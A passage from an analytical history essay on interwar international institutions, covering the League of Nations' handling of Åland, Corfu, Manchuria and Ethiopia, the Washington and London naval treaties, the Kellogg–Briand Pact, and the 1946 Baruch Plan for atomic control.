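President Woodrow Wilson had done more than anyone to create the League, but the US Constitution required two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader, proposed approving it with fourteen reservations. Under the most important, printed in *The Senate and the League of Nations* (Lodge, 1919), the United States would accept no Article 10 obligation unless Congress agreed to it in each case. Wilson replied that this would nullify the treaty and asked his supporters to vote against it.

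Some senators opposed membership on any terms. William Borah argued that the reservations would give no real protection, because once an American representative on the Council had voted for action, Congress would keep a technical right to refuse but would not dare to use it.

According to the US Senate, its members rejected the Treaty of Versailles in November 1919, by 39 votes to 55 with reservations and by 38 to 53 without them. In March 1920 the Senate again adopted a reservation on Article 10, by 56 to 26 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 237*). Four days later a majority voted for the treaty with reservations, but the vote of 49 to 35 (Annenberg Classroom, *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*) was seven short of two-thirds, and the United States never joined the League.

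Other powers joined the League and later left, as the membership list in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* shows. A member had to give two years' notice before leaving.

| Power | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France | 1920 | Stayed until the League closed in 1946 |
| Japan | 1920 | Gave notice in March 1933 |
| Italy | 1920 | Gave notice in December 1937 |
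| Germany | 1926 | Gave notice in October 1933 |
| Soviet Union | 1934 | Expelled in December 1939 for attacking Finland |
| United States | Never | |

Germany stopped taking part in the League as soon as it gave notice that it was leaving, so it never worked alongside the Soviet Union there. For most of the League's life, Britain and France were the only great powers that could be expected to uphold the Covenant.

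### Åland, Corfu and the Greek–Bulgarian border

Finland and Sweden both claimed the Åland Islands, which lie between them in the Baltic. The islanders spoke Swedish and most wanted to join Sweden. Britain brought the dispute to the Council, which consulted a committee of jurists and sent a commission to the islands. In June 1921 the Council awarded the islands to Finland but required new guarantees of self-government for the inhabitants. A separate convention that October banned fortifying them.

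Sweden lost the Åland Islands dispute and accepted the result, although no great power had threatened it. This fits the institutionalist view well, because the inquiry gave both governments a solution they could defend at home, and the ban on fortifications dealt with Sweden's fear of guns close to Stockholm. But Sweden probably would not have fought for the islands anyway, so it is hard to know how much the League changed. The Council also never had to test whether it could enforce its decision.

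Corfu was a harder case because the attacker was a great power. In August 1923 gunmen killed an Italian general and members of his staff in Greece, near the Albanian border. The officers were working for the Conference of Ambassadors, a committee of the victors of the First World War. Mussolini blamed the Greek government and demanded 50 million lire. The Italian navy then bombarded Corfu on his orders, killing civilians, and Italian forces occupied the island.

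Greece appealed to the League, but Italy denied that the Council had the right to deal with the affair. The Council left the matter to the Conference of Ambassadors. Greece paid the 50 million lire and Italy left Corfu. MacNeill (1923), in *Report on the Fourth Assembly of the League of Nations*, told the Irish government that he had found no evidence that Britain, France or Japan was willing to make Italy obey the Covenant. France had troops in the German Ruhr and did not want the League to take an interest in occupations.

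The League lacked both support and coercive backing against Italy. In his report, held at the National Library of New Zealand, New Zealand's delegate wrote that Italy had made itself liable to sanctions, but that military action was out of the question. He thought a blockade would have failed because the United States and other non-members would not have respected it. He also thought that public opinion at Geneva had made the Italians behave better towards the end. He may be right, since Italy left the island, but it left with all the money it had demanded.

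Two years later Greece was the stronger party in a dispute with Bulgaria. After a shooting on the border in October 1925, Greek troops entered Bulgaria, which appealed to the League on 22 October. Four days later the Council gave both countries sixty hours to withdraw their soldiers, and British, French and Italian officers went to observe the withdrawal. Both governments accepted on 28 October. After an inquiry, Greece had to pay compensation to Bulgaria. Greeks could fairly complain about this, because Greece had also had to pay when Italy attacked it.

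All three conditions held this time. Britain, France and Italy had just agreed the Locarno treaties, which guaranteed Germany's western borders, and they were on unusually good terms. No great power protected Greece or Bulgaria. Greece depended on seaborne trade, which the British navy could easily have stopped. Nicholas Mulder's history of interwar sanctions, *The Economic Weapon* (2022), treats the threat of economic pressure as part of the reason Greece gave way.

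### Manchuria, 1931–33

On 18 September 1931 Japanese officers set off an explosion on a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in north-eastern China. They blamed Chinese soldiers and used the incident as an excuse to seize Manchuria. The civilian government in Tokyo had not ordered this, but it could not control the army.

China appealed to the League three days later under Article 11, which dealt with threats to peace. In October the Council voted 13 to 1 for Japan to withdraw by mid-November, but under Article 11 Japan's lone vote against the resolution was enough to defeat it. In December the Council agreed to send a commission of inquiry, which Japan accepted because an inquiry would take time.

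Lord Lytton, a British former governor of Bengal, led the commission, whose other members came from France, Germany, Italy and the United States. By the time it reached Manchuria in April 1932, the Japanese army had set up a state there called Manchukuo. The commission's report appeared in October, two weeks after Japan recognized Manchukuo. The commission found that the Japanese operations on the night of the explosion were not legitimate self-defence and that Manchukuo had not come from a genuine independence movement. It also accepted that Japan had real interests and grievances in Manchuria, and proposed a self-governing region under Chinese sovereignty.

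China had meanwhile moved the dispute to the Assembly under Article 15, where the votes of the two parties could not block a report. On 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted one based on Lytton's conclusions. Japan voted against it and Siam abstained. Members agreed not to recognize Manchukuo, but none applied sanctions. China and Japan had never declared war, and the Assembly avoided finding that Japan had "resorted to war", which would have triggered Article 16.

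Japan gave notice in March that it would leave. It lost very little by leaving. The League's handbook, revised after the withdrawal took effect, still listed Japan as governing the Pacific islands under a League mandate.

The Assembly voted seventeen months after the explosion, but even a faster report would have needed countries willing to act on it. The United States, Japan's biggest export market, was outside the League, and President Hoover opposed economic sanctions because he thought they could lead to war. The Soviet Union, which bordered Manchuria, was also outside the League. Britain was in the middle of an economic crisis and did not want to fight Japan in Asia. In February 1933 it stopped arms exports to Japan and also to China, the country under attack, then lifted the embargo after about two weeks, when no other power had followed.

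The League had the acquiescence of most small states, which wanted it to do more, but it lacked support and coercive backing. Events in Shanghai also suggest that the lack of support mattered. When Japanese forces attacked Chinese districts of the city in January 1932, Britain, France and the United States had large investments and thousands of residents there. Diplomats from the three countries helped to arrange a truce, and the Japanese troops withdrew within months.

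### Ethiopia, 1935–36

Italy had colonies on two sides of Ethiopia and had already tried to conquer it in the 1890s. When Ethiopia joined the League in 1923, MacNeill reported evidence that Britain and Italy had an understanding about dividing it into spheres of influence. He expected them to give up that understanding now that all League members had guaranteed Ethiopia's territory.

After a clash at Walwal, near the border of Italian Somaliland, Ethiopia appealed to the League in January 1935. Months of conciliation followed while Italy shipped an army to East Africa. Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October. On 7 October every member of the Council except Italy agreed that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. The League had identified the aggressor within four days of the invasion, so slow fact-finding does not explain what happened next.

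Fifty-two states joined a committee to co-ordinate sanctions, and Papers Past's *Sanctions Date* reports that they chose 18 November as the starting date. They agreed to sell Italy no arms, lend it no money and buy nothing from it except gold and silver. They also banned exports to Italy of certain materials, and the list in the Irish Statute Book included rubber, aluminium, iron ore, scrap iron, nickel, tin, and mules and other transport animals. The nickel ban could hurt Italy because Canada controlled about 80 per cent of world output, according to Papers Past's *The Sanctions*.

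The list did not include coal, steel or oil. Italy could not buy scrap iron from League members, but it could still buy finished steel. Time's *The League Sanctions* reported that Britain had wanted members to sell Italy nothing, but other governments blocked this and adopted a short French list instead. In November a committee approved a Canadian proposal, quoted in Papers Past's *League Action*, to add oil, coal and steel "as soon as conditions necessary to render this extension effective have been realised". In practice this meant waiting to see what exporters outside the League would do.

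The United States was the main country outside the League. It had banned arms sales to both sides under a new neutrality law, and the Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, asked American firms not to profit from selling oil and other war supplies. He had no legal power to stop them, and their oil sales to Italy rose. But Romania and the Soviet Union, both League members, normally supplied much more of Italy's oil than the Americans did. League experts concluded in February 1936 that an embargo could work in three to four months if the United States limited its sales to their usual level. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later recalled Mussolini saying that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. The remark is poor evidence, because Mussolini was boasting about a danger he had escaped and the experts' estimate was much longer, but oil was clearly Italy's weak point.

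American oil was therefore both a real difficulty and a convenient excuse. The French prime minister, Pierre Laval, wanted Italy as an ally against Germany. The British foreign secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, feared that Mussolini would answer an oil embargo by attacking the British fleet. Laval later told the French parliament that he and Hoare had agreed in September, before the invasion, to rule out military sanctions, a naval blockade and the closing of the Suez Canal. On 11 September, just after that agreement, Hoare made a famous speech at Geneva promising collective resistance to aggression.

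Closing the Suez Canal would have been the most direct way to stop the war, because Italian troops and supplies passed through it to reach East Africa. Britain had forces in Egypt and could have closed it. An 1888 convention required the canal to stay open to all ships, even in wartime. But according to Time, delegates at Geneva had concluded that League members need not honour a treaty that conflicted with the Covenant, so Britain would have had a legal argument for closing the canal. Britain kept it open mainly because closing it would probably have meant war with Italy, and the British were not sure that France would help.

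In December, with a decision on an oil embargo due, Hoare and Laval drew up a plan to end the war. Italy would receive large areas in the north and south-east and exclusive economic rights over much of the south. Ethiopia would get a port and a strip of land leading to it. French newspapers published the terms, causing an outcry in Britain, and Hoare resigned. The governments dropped the plan but also put off the embargo. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, which the peace treaties had demilitarized, and France became still less willing to lose Italy's support.

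Under the sanctions that did apply, Italy's exports to participating countries fell sharply and its gold reserves shrank. In December 1935 the government held a day on which women gave up their wedding rings for the gold. But a ban on imports from Italy worked only by using up the money Italy needed to buy goods elsewhere. Together We Learn's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* cites the judgment that such measures could have succeeded only if the war had lasted until the gold ran out. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936, less than six months after sanctions began, and members lifted the sanctions on 15 July.

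Acquiescence came closer to holding than one might expect. About fifty states kept sanctions against Italy in force until the end, although Austria and Hungary refused to take part and Switzerland would not support the ban on Italian goods. Coercive backing existed in the sense that Britain and France had the means to stop Italy, but support failed because both governments had decided beforehand to risk very little.

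Even so, the Ethiopian case counts against Mearsheimer's stronger claim that institutions have minimal influence. Yugoslavia gave up one of its best export markets to help a distant country, and British voters who had taken the Covenant seriously forced a foreign secretary out of office. Fifty governments would probably not have done as much without the League.

### Whether American membership would have changed the result

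MacNeill believed in 1923 that the absence of the United States and Germany left the League ineffective for its main purpose. American membership would have removed one common excuse for not cutting off trade, that American firms would take it over. But the only version of membership that had a majority in the Senate was Lodge's. Under his reservations, Congress would have decided each time whether to use force, and the United States could have let its citizens keep trading with nationals of a Covenant-breaking state who lived outside that state.

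American membership in the League would probably have made little difference over Manchuria. An American official sat with the Council for part of October 1931, an American general served on the Lytton Commission, and Washington refused to recognize Japan's gains before the League did the same. The United States was already doing almost everything short of imposing sanctions, which Hoover did not want.

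American membership is more likely to have made a difference in Ethiopia. If Congress had been willing to limit oil sales, it would have met the experts' condition for a successful embargo. But in 1935 Congress was passing neutrality laws to keep the country out of foreign wars, and League membership would not by itself have changed that. Laval would also still have wanted Italy on his side.

American membership in the League was likely to help only if Americans were also willing to use their power. The best argument for a different result rests on a separate treaty that Wilson promised France in 1919, under which the United States would defend France against Germany. Britain made the same promise on condition that the Americans ratified theirs, so both guarantees lapsed when the Senate did not act. With those guarantees, France might have needed Italy less in 1935. But this would have required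 the United States to stay ready to defend France for sixteen years, a much larger change than joining the League.

### What historians have made of the League

After 1945 most historians wrote about the League as a failure. Since the end of the Cold War, many have paid more attention to its work on health, refugees, drugs and finance. The handbook describes much of this work, including a common type of passport, uniform rules for measuring river boats, and a 1931 convention that made danger signs triangular and required red on prohibition signs. For a year in 1933–34, a League commission governed Leticia, a strip of land that Colombia and Peru both claimed, before handing it back to Colombia.

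Realists can accept most of this, because a country loses nothing by having triangular road signs. Governments often stayed out of technical agreements that demanded a real sacrifice. A 1927 convention to abolish bans and restrictions on trade failed when the main trading states did not join. The rescue of Austria's public finances, which MacNeill called the one notable success reported to the 1923 Assembly, did demand sacrifices from the Austrian government. It also met all three conditions: Britain, France and other states guaranteed a loan, Austria badly needed it, and a League commissioner could withhold the money if Austria did not carry out reforms.

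Maiolo and Robson argue that the League's overriding purpose was to give its leading powers, including the United States, control, backed by force, over the world's resources, weapons and people. They reject the view that it was a noble experiment that fell short. They point to the mandates, the former German and Ottoman territories that Britain, France and other states governed in the League's name. Their argument is close to the realist view that institutions serve the strong, and it explains why the League could look powerful in Syria but helpless in Manchuria.

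The view that the League served the great powers does not fully explain why they accepted any outside scrutiny of their mandates. They had to send annual reports to a commission whose members mostly came from states without mandates, and their officials had to answer its questions. Susan Pedersen's *The Guardians* (2015) argues that this publicity made imperial rule harder to defend, even though the commission could not force a government to change its policy. The League may have served the great powers while also causing them trouble they had not intended.

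Mulder raises a different problem: sanctions can frighten governments without being effective. Germany, Italy and Japan all depended on imported raw materials, and all had seen what the Allied blockade did to Germany in the First World War. On his account, the threat of more sanctions encouraged them to become harder to blockade, first by producing substitutes at home and then by conquering territory with the materials they lacked. In March 1936, with sanctions still in force, Mussolini announced a programme of economic self-sufficiency. Later that year Hitler began a four-year plan to prepare Germany for war, which included making fuel from coal.

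This complicates the idea of coercive backing, because the same threat that restrained Greece in 1925 may have made stronger states more dangerous. It is hard to say how much of their behaviour the threat explains, because the Depression had already wrecked world trade and left these countries short of foreign currency. In the 1920s, Hitler had also written about conquering land in eastern Europe. Japanese officers were planning for self-sufficiency well before 1931, when the League had not yet imposed sanctions on anyone, though these officers had studied the wartime blockade closely.

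## The interwar naval treaties, 1922–1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was almost the opposite of the League. Its five members were all great powers, and it set precise limits on the tonnage of warships and the calibre of their guns. It had no staff, inspectors or penalties, but its members still destroyed some of their most valuable weapons to comply with it.

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning to build more capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Japan's parliament had approved a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress had approved the biggest naval expansion in American history. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by listing the ships he wanted each country to give up. He began with 30 American ones, half of them still under construction.

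### What the five powers agreed

The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these totals:

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

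The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the three largest navies to a ratio of 5:5:3 in capital ships. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, no country could start building one for ten years. Smaller warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but each country could build as many as it liked.

Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) puts the capital ships given up, including unfinished ones, at 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. The treaty gave each navy six months to make the first condemned ships unfit to fight, through steps such as removing their guns and ammunition, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. In 1924 the US Navy sank the *Washington*, a battleship about three-quarters complete.

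Japan's share was the hardest to settle. Its naval staff believed it needed 70 per cent of American strength to defeat a fleet that had crossed the Pacific, and Hughes offered 60. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain could not strengthen its base in Hong Kong, but Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. Without forward bases, an American fleet would reach Japanese waters short of fuel and in need of repairs, so 60 per cent might be enough. The historian Roger Dingman notes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that American code-breakers were also reading Japan's cables, which confirmed press reports of what Tokyo would accept.

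### Checking without inspectors

The negotiators seem never to have considered an inspection agency, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968). Each government had to tell the others when it authorized, began and finished a replacement capital ship, and how large the ship was. Beyond that, navies relied on intelligence, including from their attachés, the officers posted to embassies abroad. The US Office of Naval Intelligence had only 42 staff by 1920, according to Munson, a US Navy officer.

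This was nearly enough for capital ships. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that thousands of people could see, so no country could expect to hide an extra one. A ship's weight was much harder to check, because an attaché looking at a cruiser from the dock could not tell 10,000 tons from 11,000.

Most of the cheating was therefore about weight. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers exceeded 11,000 tons, and its battleships of the 1930s exceeded 40,000, though Italy reported both as within the limits. Japan's *Myōkō*-class cruisers displaced about 11,250 tons, and the military history site Weapons and Warfare reports that the naval staff knew its changes to the design would break the limit. Other countries found loopholes. The treaty did not count reserve water for a ship's boilers, so Britain used it as part of the torpedo protection in two new battleships.

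The 1968 study concluded that the signatories appeared to have honoured the naval treaties, which is too generous. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, accepts that cheating was extensive but still defends the treaties. That is reasonable, since a cruiser 12 per cent overweight matters much less than an extra battleship. But the overweight ships also show that governments cheated where they expected to get away with it.

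Open breaches brought little response. In 1935 France began building a battleship that put it over its allowance for new battleships, and no country punished it. When Britain objected, France replied that Britain had just signed a naval agreement with Germany that undid part of the Treaty of Versailles.

The lack of inspectors also allowed false suspicions to grow. Japan let almost no foreigners visit the Pacific islands it governed under a League mandate, and American officers became convinced that it was secretly fortifying them. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study found that Japanese records did not support this belief, but it made Americans less willing to trust Japan on other matters. Inspection could have helped Japan as well as the United States.

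### The race in cruisers

Part of the naval race moved to ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit, although Hughes had told the conference that the treaty "absolutely ends" the race. The ceiling of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns became the standard design for new cruisers, because no navy wanted to build weaker ones than its rivals could. Japan's heavy cruisers were faster and better armed than American ones, and its navy meant them as substitutes for battleships, according to Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*. Engvig, in *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic*, finds that the treaty also led navies to put more effort into submarines and aircraft carriers. Similarly, AI developers could respond to a limit on compute by finding ways to do more with less of it.

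Arms Control Wonk overstates the point when it calls the ten-year pause in battleship building a fiction. Navies did stop building battleships, which were the most expensive ships afloat. Naval budgets also fell in the 1920s, so governments cannot have spent all the savings on cruisers.

A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to close the gap. France and Italy declined to attend, and Britain and the United States quarrelled over the number and size of cruisers. Britain wanted 70 to protect its trade routes, while the Americans wanted the two navies to have equal cruiser strength at a lower total.

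The London Naval Treaty of 1930 did better, partly because the Depression had made every government anxious to save money. It extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. According to the official text held by the National Library of New Zealand, it also set total tonnages for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and divided cruisers into two groups by gun size. It closed a loophole that had exempted aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons. But France and Italy stayed out of the tonnage totals, which applied only to Britain, the United States and Japan.

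Japan's cabinet had resolved to demand 70 per cent of American tonnage both in heavy cruisers and in smaller ships as a whole, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Japan got 69.75 per cent overall but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. To soften this, the United States agreed to delay finishing its last heavy cruisers, so that Japan would still have 72 per cent of the American strength in 1935. Stimson, by then Secretary of State, hinted that Britain and the United States would sign without Japan if it refused, which is the kind of pressure Gruber describes.

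### Why Japan left

Admiral Katō Kanji, who had opposed the Washington terms from the start, led the resistance in Tokyo. He was a different man from Katō Tomosaburō, who had negotiated those terms and died in 1923. Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the Emperor's help to get the London treaty approved. A gunman shot Hamaguchi soon afterwards, and he died the following year. Over the next few years Katō Kanji's supporters drove officers who favoured the treaties out of influential posts.

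After Japan seized Manchuria and announced it was leaving the League, its navy demanded the same limit as Britain and the United States. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and under the treaty's rules one country's notice ended it for everyone. Japanese delegates walked out of a second London conference in January 1936, and both treaties expired at the end of that year. Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker agreement in March 1936, which limited the size of ships but not their number, and let members exceed its limits if a country outside it did so.

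Honour had much to do with Japan's decision. By the 1930s many Japanese saw the 5:5:3 ratio as a mark of inferiority, and American negotiators would not give it up. But Japan also had less reason to fear an arms race than before. In 1921 Japanese naval leaders had accepted the ratio because they thought they could not win a race with American shipyards, and President Harding had told Hughes to threaten one if persuasion failed. Congress then left the US Navy below its treaty limits for years. Even in 1936, according to Arms Control Wonk, American plans did not aim to reach the permitted strength until 1942. Public support for disarmament made it hard for Roosevelt to threaten Japan with a race.

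In the terms of Downs and colleagues, Japan now expected to lose less by ending the agreement and, as its ambitions in Asia grew, to gain more. Its leaders misjudged the loss, and by September 1941 a government paper was warning them that the US Navy would soon overtake theirs.

### Restraint, or a record of what suited everyone

Costlow argues that the treaty mostly confirmed decisions governments had already made. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume there would be no great war for ten years. Congress was tired of paying for battleships. Katō Tomosaburō said privately that Japan had no chance of building its planned fleet and that he wanted an excuse to scrap it. He also told colleagues that the ratio would limit two countries that could easily outbuild Japan. On this evidence, the treaty was fairly shallow, and judging it against the pre-war and wartime building plans overstates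 how many ships it prevented.

But governments that can't afford all their planned ships may still build some of them. None of the three wanted to stop alone, and without an agreement the United States would hardly have sunk a new battleship that was nearly ready. The treaties also seem to have delayed later construction, even after they stopped suiting Japan's admirals. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaties expired. Japan, which had defied the League over Manchuria years earlier, started no new battleship until November 1937, although its admirals had long wanted a bigger fleet.

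American critics later complained that the treaties had delayed their own navy rather than a rival's. The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed them for leaving Guam and the Philippines undefended. Stimson answered that Congress and the president, supported by the public, had prevented construction, since the United States was not even building what the treaties allowed. He was right about the limits on ships but not about the freeze on bases. Costlow adds that Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next treaty might scrap. If so, the treaties contributed to the weakness Morison described, but more because Americans expected further limits than because of the treaties' terms.

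The first two conditions fit this history well. The treaty worked while the three leading naval powers supported it and ended when one of them stopped. France and Italy acquiesced, and Germany, bound by the Treaty of Versailles, could not obstruct it. Coercive backing is harder for realists to find here, because nobody had promised to use force or sanctions against a violator. The only threat was that the others would start building again, as in the repeated game without extra penalties. Realists can fairly reply that this threat depended on American industrial power, but it was not coercive backing as defined here, and it helped keep the number of battleships down for nearly fifteen years.

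### The Kellogg–Briand Pact

The signatories of the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, named after the American and French foreign ministers, renounced war as an instrument of national policy and promised to settle disputes peacefully. France and the United States drafted it and invited all other countries to join, and almost every state did. The pact set no precise limits, and it had no organization to run it and no threat or penalty to enforce it. Germany, Italy and Japan all signed, and within little more than a decade all three had invaded other countries. *The False Dawn of International Law*, published by War on the Rocks, recounts how scholars have since used the pact as a cautionary tale of naivety.

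The Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro disagree. In *The Internationalists* (2017), they argue that the pact changed what a war could legally achieve. Before 1928, states had a right of conquest. A country could go to war over a debt or a border, and other countries would recognize its title to the land it took. Carnegie Council's *Was the 1928 Paris Peace Pact really a failure?* gives the example of President Polk, who could present the American war against Mexico in 1846 as entirely lawful. Once war was illegal, a conqueror no longer gained valid title, and other countries could refuse to recognize its gains, as in the early case of Manchukuo.

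Hathaway and Shapiro's evidence is a count of conquests. Conquests happened every ten months on average between 1816 and 1928, but about once every four years in recent decades, according to Bunk, a history website. An average state could once expect to be conquered in a person's lifetime. Since the Second World War, the rate has been one or two conquests per thousand years, as Waging Nonviolence (2018) reports. They add that most land seized between 1928 and 1945 went back to its earlier owners after the war.

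The main objection is that the timing doesn't fit. Hathaway and Shapiro find that conquest declined decisively only from 1948, and they allow that nuclear weapons may have contributed, as Max Boot points out in his New York Times review, *When the Governments of the World Agreed to Banish War* (2017). By then the United Nations also existed, and the United States was far stronger than it had been in 1928. According to ISSF's *Roundtable XXI-15*, Hathaway and Shapiro answer that the pact took time to work and that the later institutions could not have existed without it. This may be true, but a count of conquests cannot show it, because the pact, the UN and nuclear weapons all came before the decline.

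The count has problems too. An article at the History News Network raises the questions of how the researchers treated nineteenth-century colonial expansion, and why European empires kept using force against their subjects after 1928 if attitudes to war had changed so much. The Allied victory also accounts for much of the return of conquered land. Japan lost Manchuria, but it also lost Korea and Taiwan, which it had taken long before the pact.

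The Baltic states are a better case for Hathaway and Shapiro. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 and kept them after the war, but the United States never recognized the annexation. When the three countries became independent again in 1991, many governments treated them as old states recovering their sovereignty. Nonrecognition had preserved their legal claim for half a century, though they regained their territory only when the Soviet Union was collapsing.

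## The Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1946

The naval treaties worked without inspectors because no country could hide a battleship. Atomic bombs were a harder problem because a country could make the material for them in the same plants that served a peaceful power industry. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed handing the dangerous parts of that industry to an international authority.

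The UN General Assembly had created an Atomic Energy Commission that January, made up of the eleven Security Council members and Canada. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee passed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency in Tennessee. The best-known consultant was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. After about seven weeks, the consultants presented their conclusions in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

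### Why inspection would not be enough

The consultants first tried to design inspections for a treaty that banned atomic weapons, but decided unanimously that inspection alone could not work. Much of the process for making power station fuel is the same as for making bomb explosive. Both start from uranium, and a reactor that produces heat can also produce plutonium. An inspector in a lawful plant would therefore have to judge how its owners meant to use the product.

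Inspectors would also need to know as much as the engineers they were checking, because they could hardly look for a factory whose design they had never heard of. But good scientists would not want a job auditing other people's work for signs of bad faith. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant of one type would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.

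The consultants worried mainly that if every country ran its own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that this suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme. Keohane and Martin later argued that reliable information could calm such fears. The consultants thought no inspectors could supply information that reliable while countries ran their own plants.

### An authority that owned the dangerous stages

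The Baruch Plan proposed changing which atomic activities were legal for countries and companies. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines and refineries, operate the plants that made material suitable for bombs, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do other research, use radioactive materials in medicine and run the safer kinds of reactor under licence.

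Under the plan, inspectors would not need to guess at motives, because a uranium mine opened by anyone except the Authority would itself be a violation. A forest ranger can enforce a ban on all campfires by looking for smoke, but if the rule allows cooking fires, the ranger has to check what each fire is for.

The scheme depended on the facts that uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction and that rich deposits existed in relatively few places. It also relied on the consultants' mistaken belief that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in other isotopes, so that a country would need complex equipment to turn it into a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that other scientists criticized this idea as soon as the plan became public, and that it has not proved workable since.

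The consultants also planned for the possibility that a country would seize the plants on its territory. They did not think the UN could defend a plant against its host country, so they wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would still have similar ones on theirs. This balance was meant to stop the first country to cheat from winning outright, as it could in the repeated game.

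They left open the large question of when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that production had to end at some stage, but not necessarily when the Authority began work.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but added punishment. The consultants had said nothing about enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history.

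Baruch listed five offences, including possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants and wilfully interfering with the Authority's work. He wanted governments to fix the penalties in advance and make them as certain as possible. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment, but Baruch wanted no veto over punishments for these offences. He argued that there would be no time for debate, since a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

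Baruch was trying to supply the coercive backing that the League had often lacked. But some American officials thought he was moving too fast. In *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, Doyle advised Acheson that it was unwise to raise enforcement yet. Time reported that UN delegates praised the speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could stop it only by threatening war, and they could do that however the Council voted. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. That seems right for a violation by the United States or the Soviet Union, but it is less clear for one by a smaller country under a great power's protection, where a veto could have left the other members without legal authority to act. Even so, Baruch risked a great deal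 for a clause of limited use, and it gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to refuse the plan.

### Ban first or controls first

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), which proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. Committees under the Security Council would organize the exchange of scientific information and see that members kept the agreement, and the veto would stay.

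Critics said Gromyko's plan left enforcement to the violators. Gromyko replied on 31 July that the Council could impose sanctions, but he also said that Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control (N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*). His plan resembled the Kellogg–Briand Pact but added a deadline for scrapping weapons. Baruch had already rejected that approach in his speech, arguing that nobody would believe a simple promise again.

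Much of the dispute was over the order of steps. The United States would give up its weapons only as each stage of control came into force, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons before anything else. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* concludes that neither side changed its position in the six months after Baruch's speech.

Whether disarmament or international controls came first, one side would have been exposed. If the Americans had scrapped their bombs first, they would have had no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. If controls had come first, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs and could still decide to keep them. The Americans could also have used what the foreigners learned about Soviet mines and plants to choose bombing targets.

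Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch's plan began with a survey of raw materials, so it asked the Soviets to give up their advantages before the Americans decided whether to continue. In a letter of 23 July, excerpted by UC San Diego (1946), Wallace also wrote that other countries could see the United States testing atomic bombs at Bikini, producing more of them and seeking air bases across half the globe.

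The American arsenal was tiny. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a war plan of January 1946 that assumed 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few bombs there were. The real American lead was in plants, expertise and uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, was secretly buying ore abroad, and in December 1945 he claimed control of 97 per cent of the world's uranium output. Three months later, the consultants proposed that no country should own uranium.

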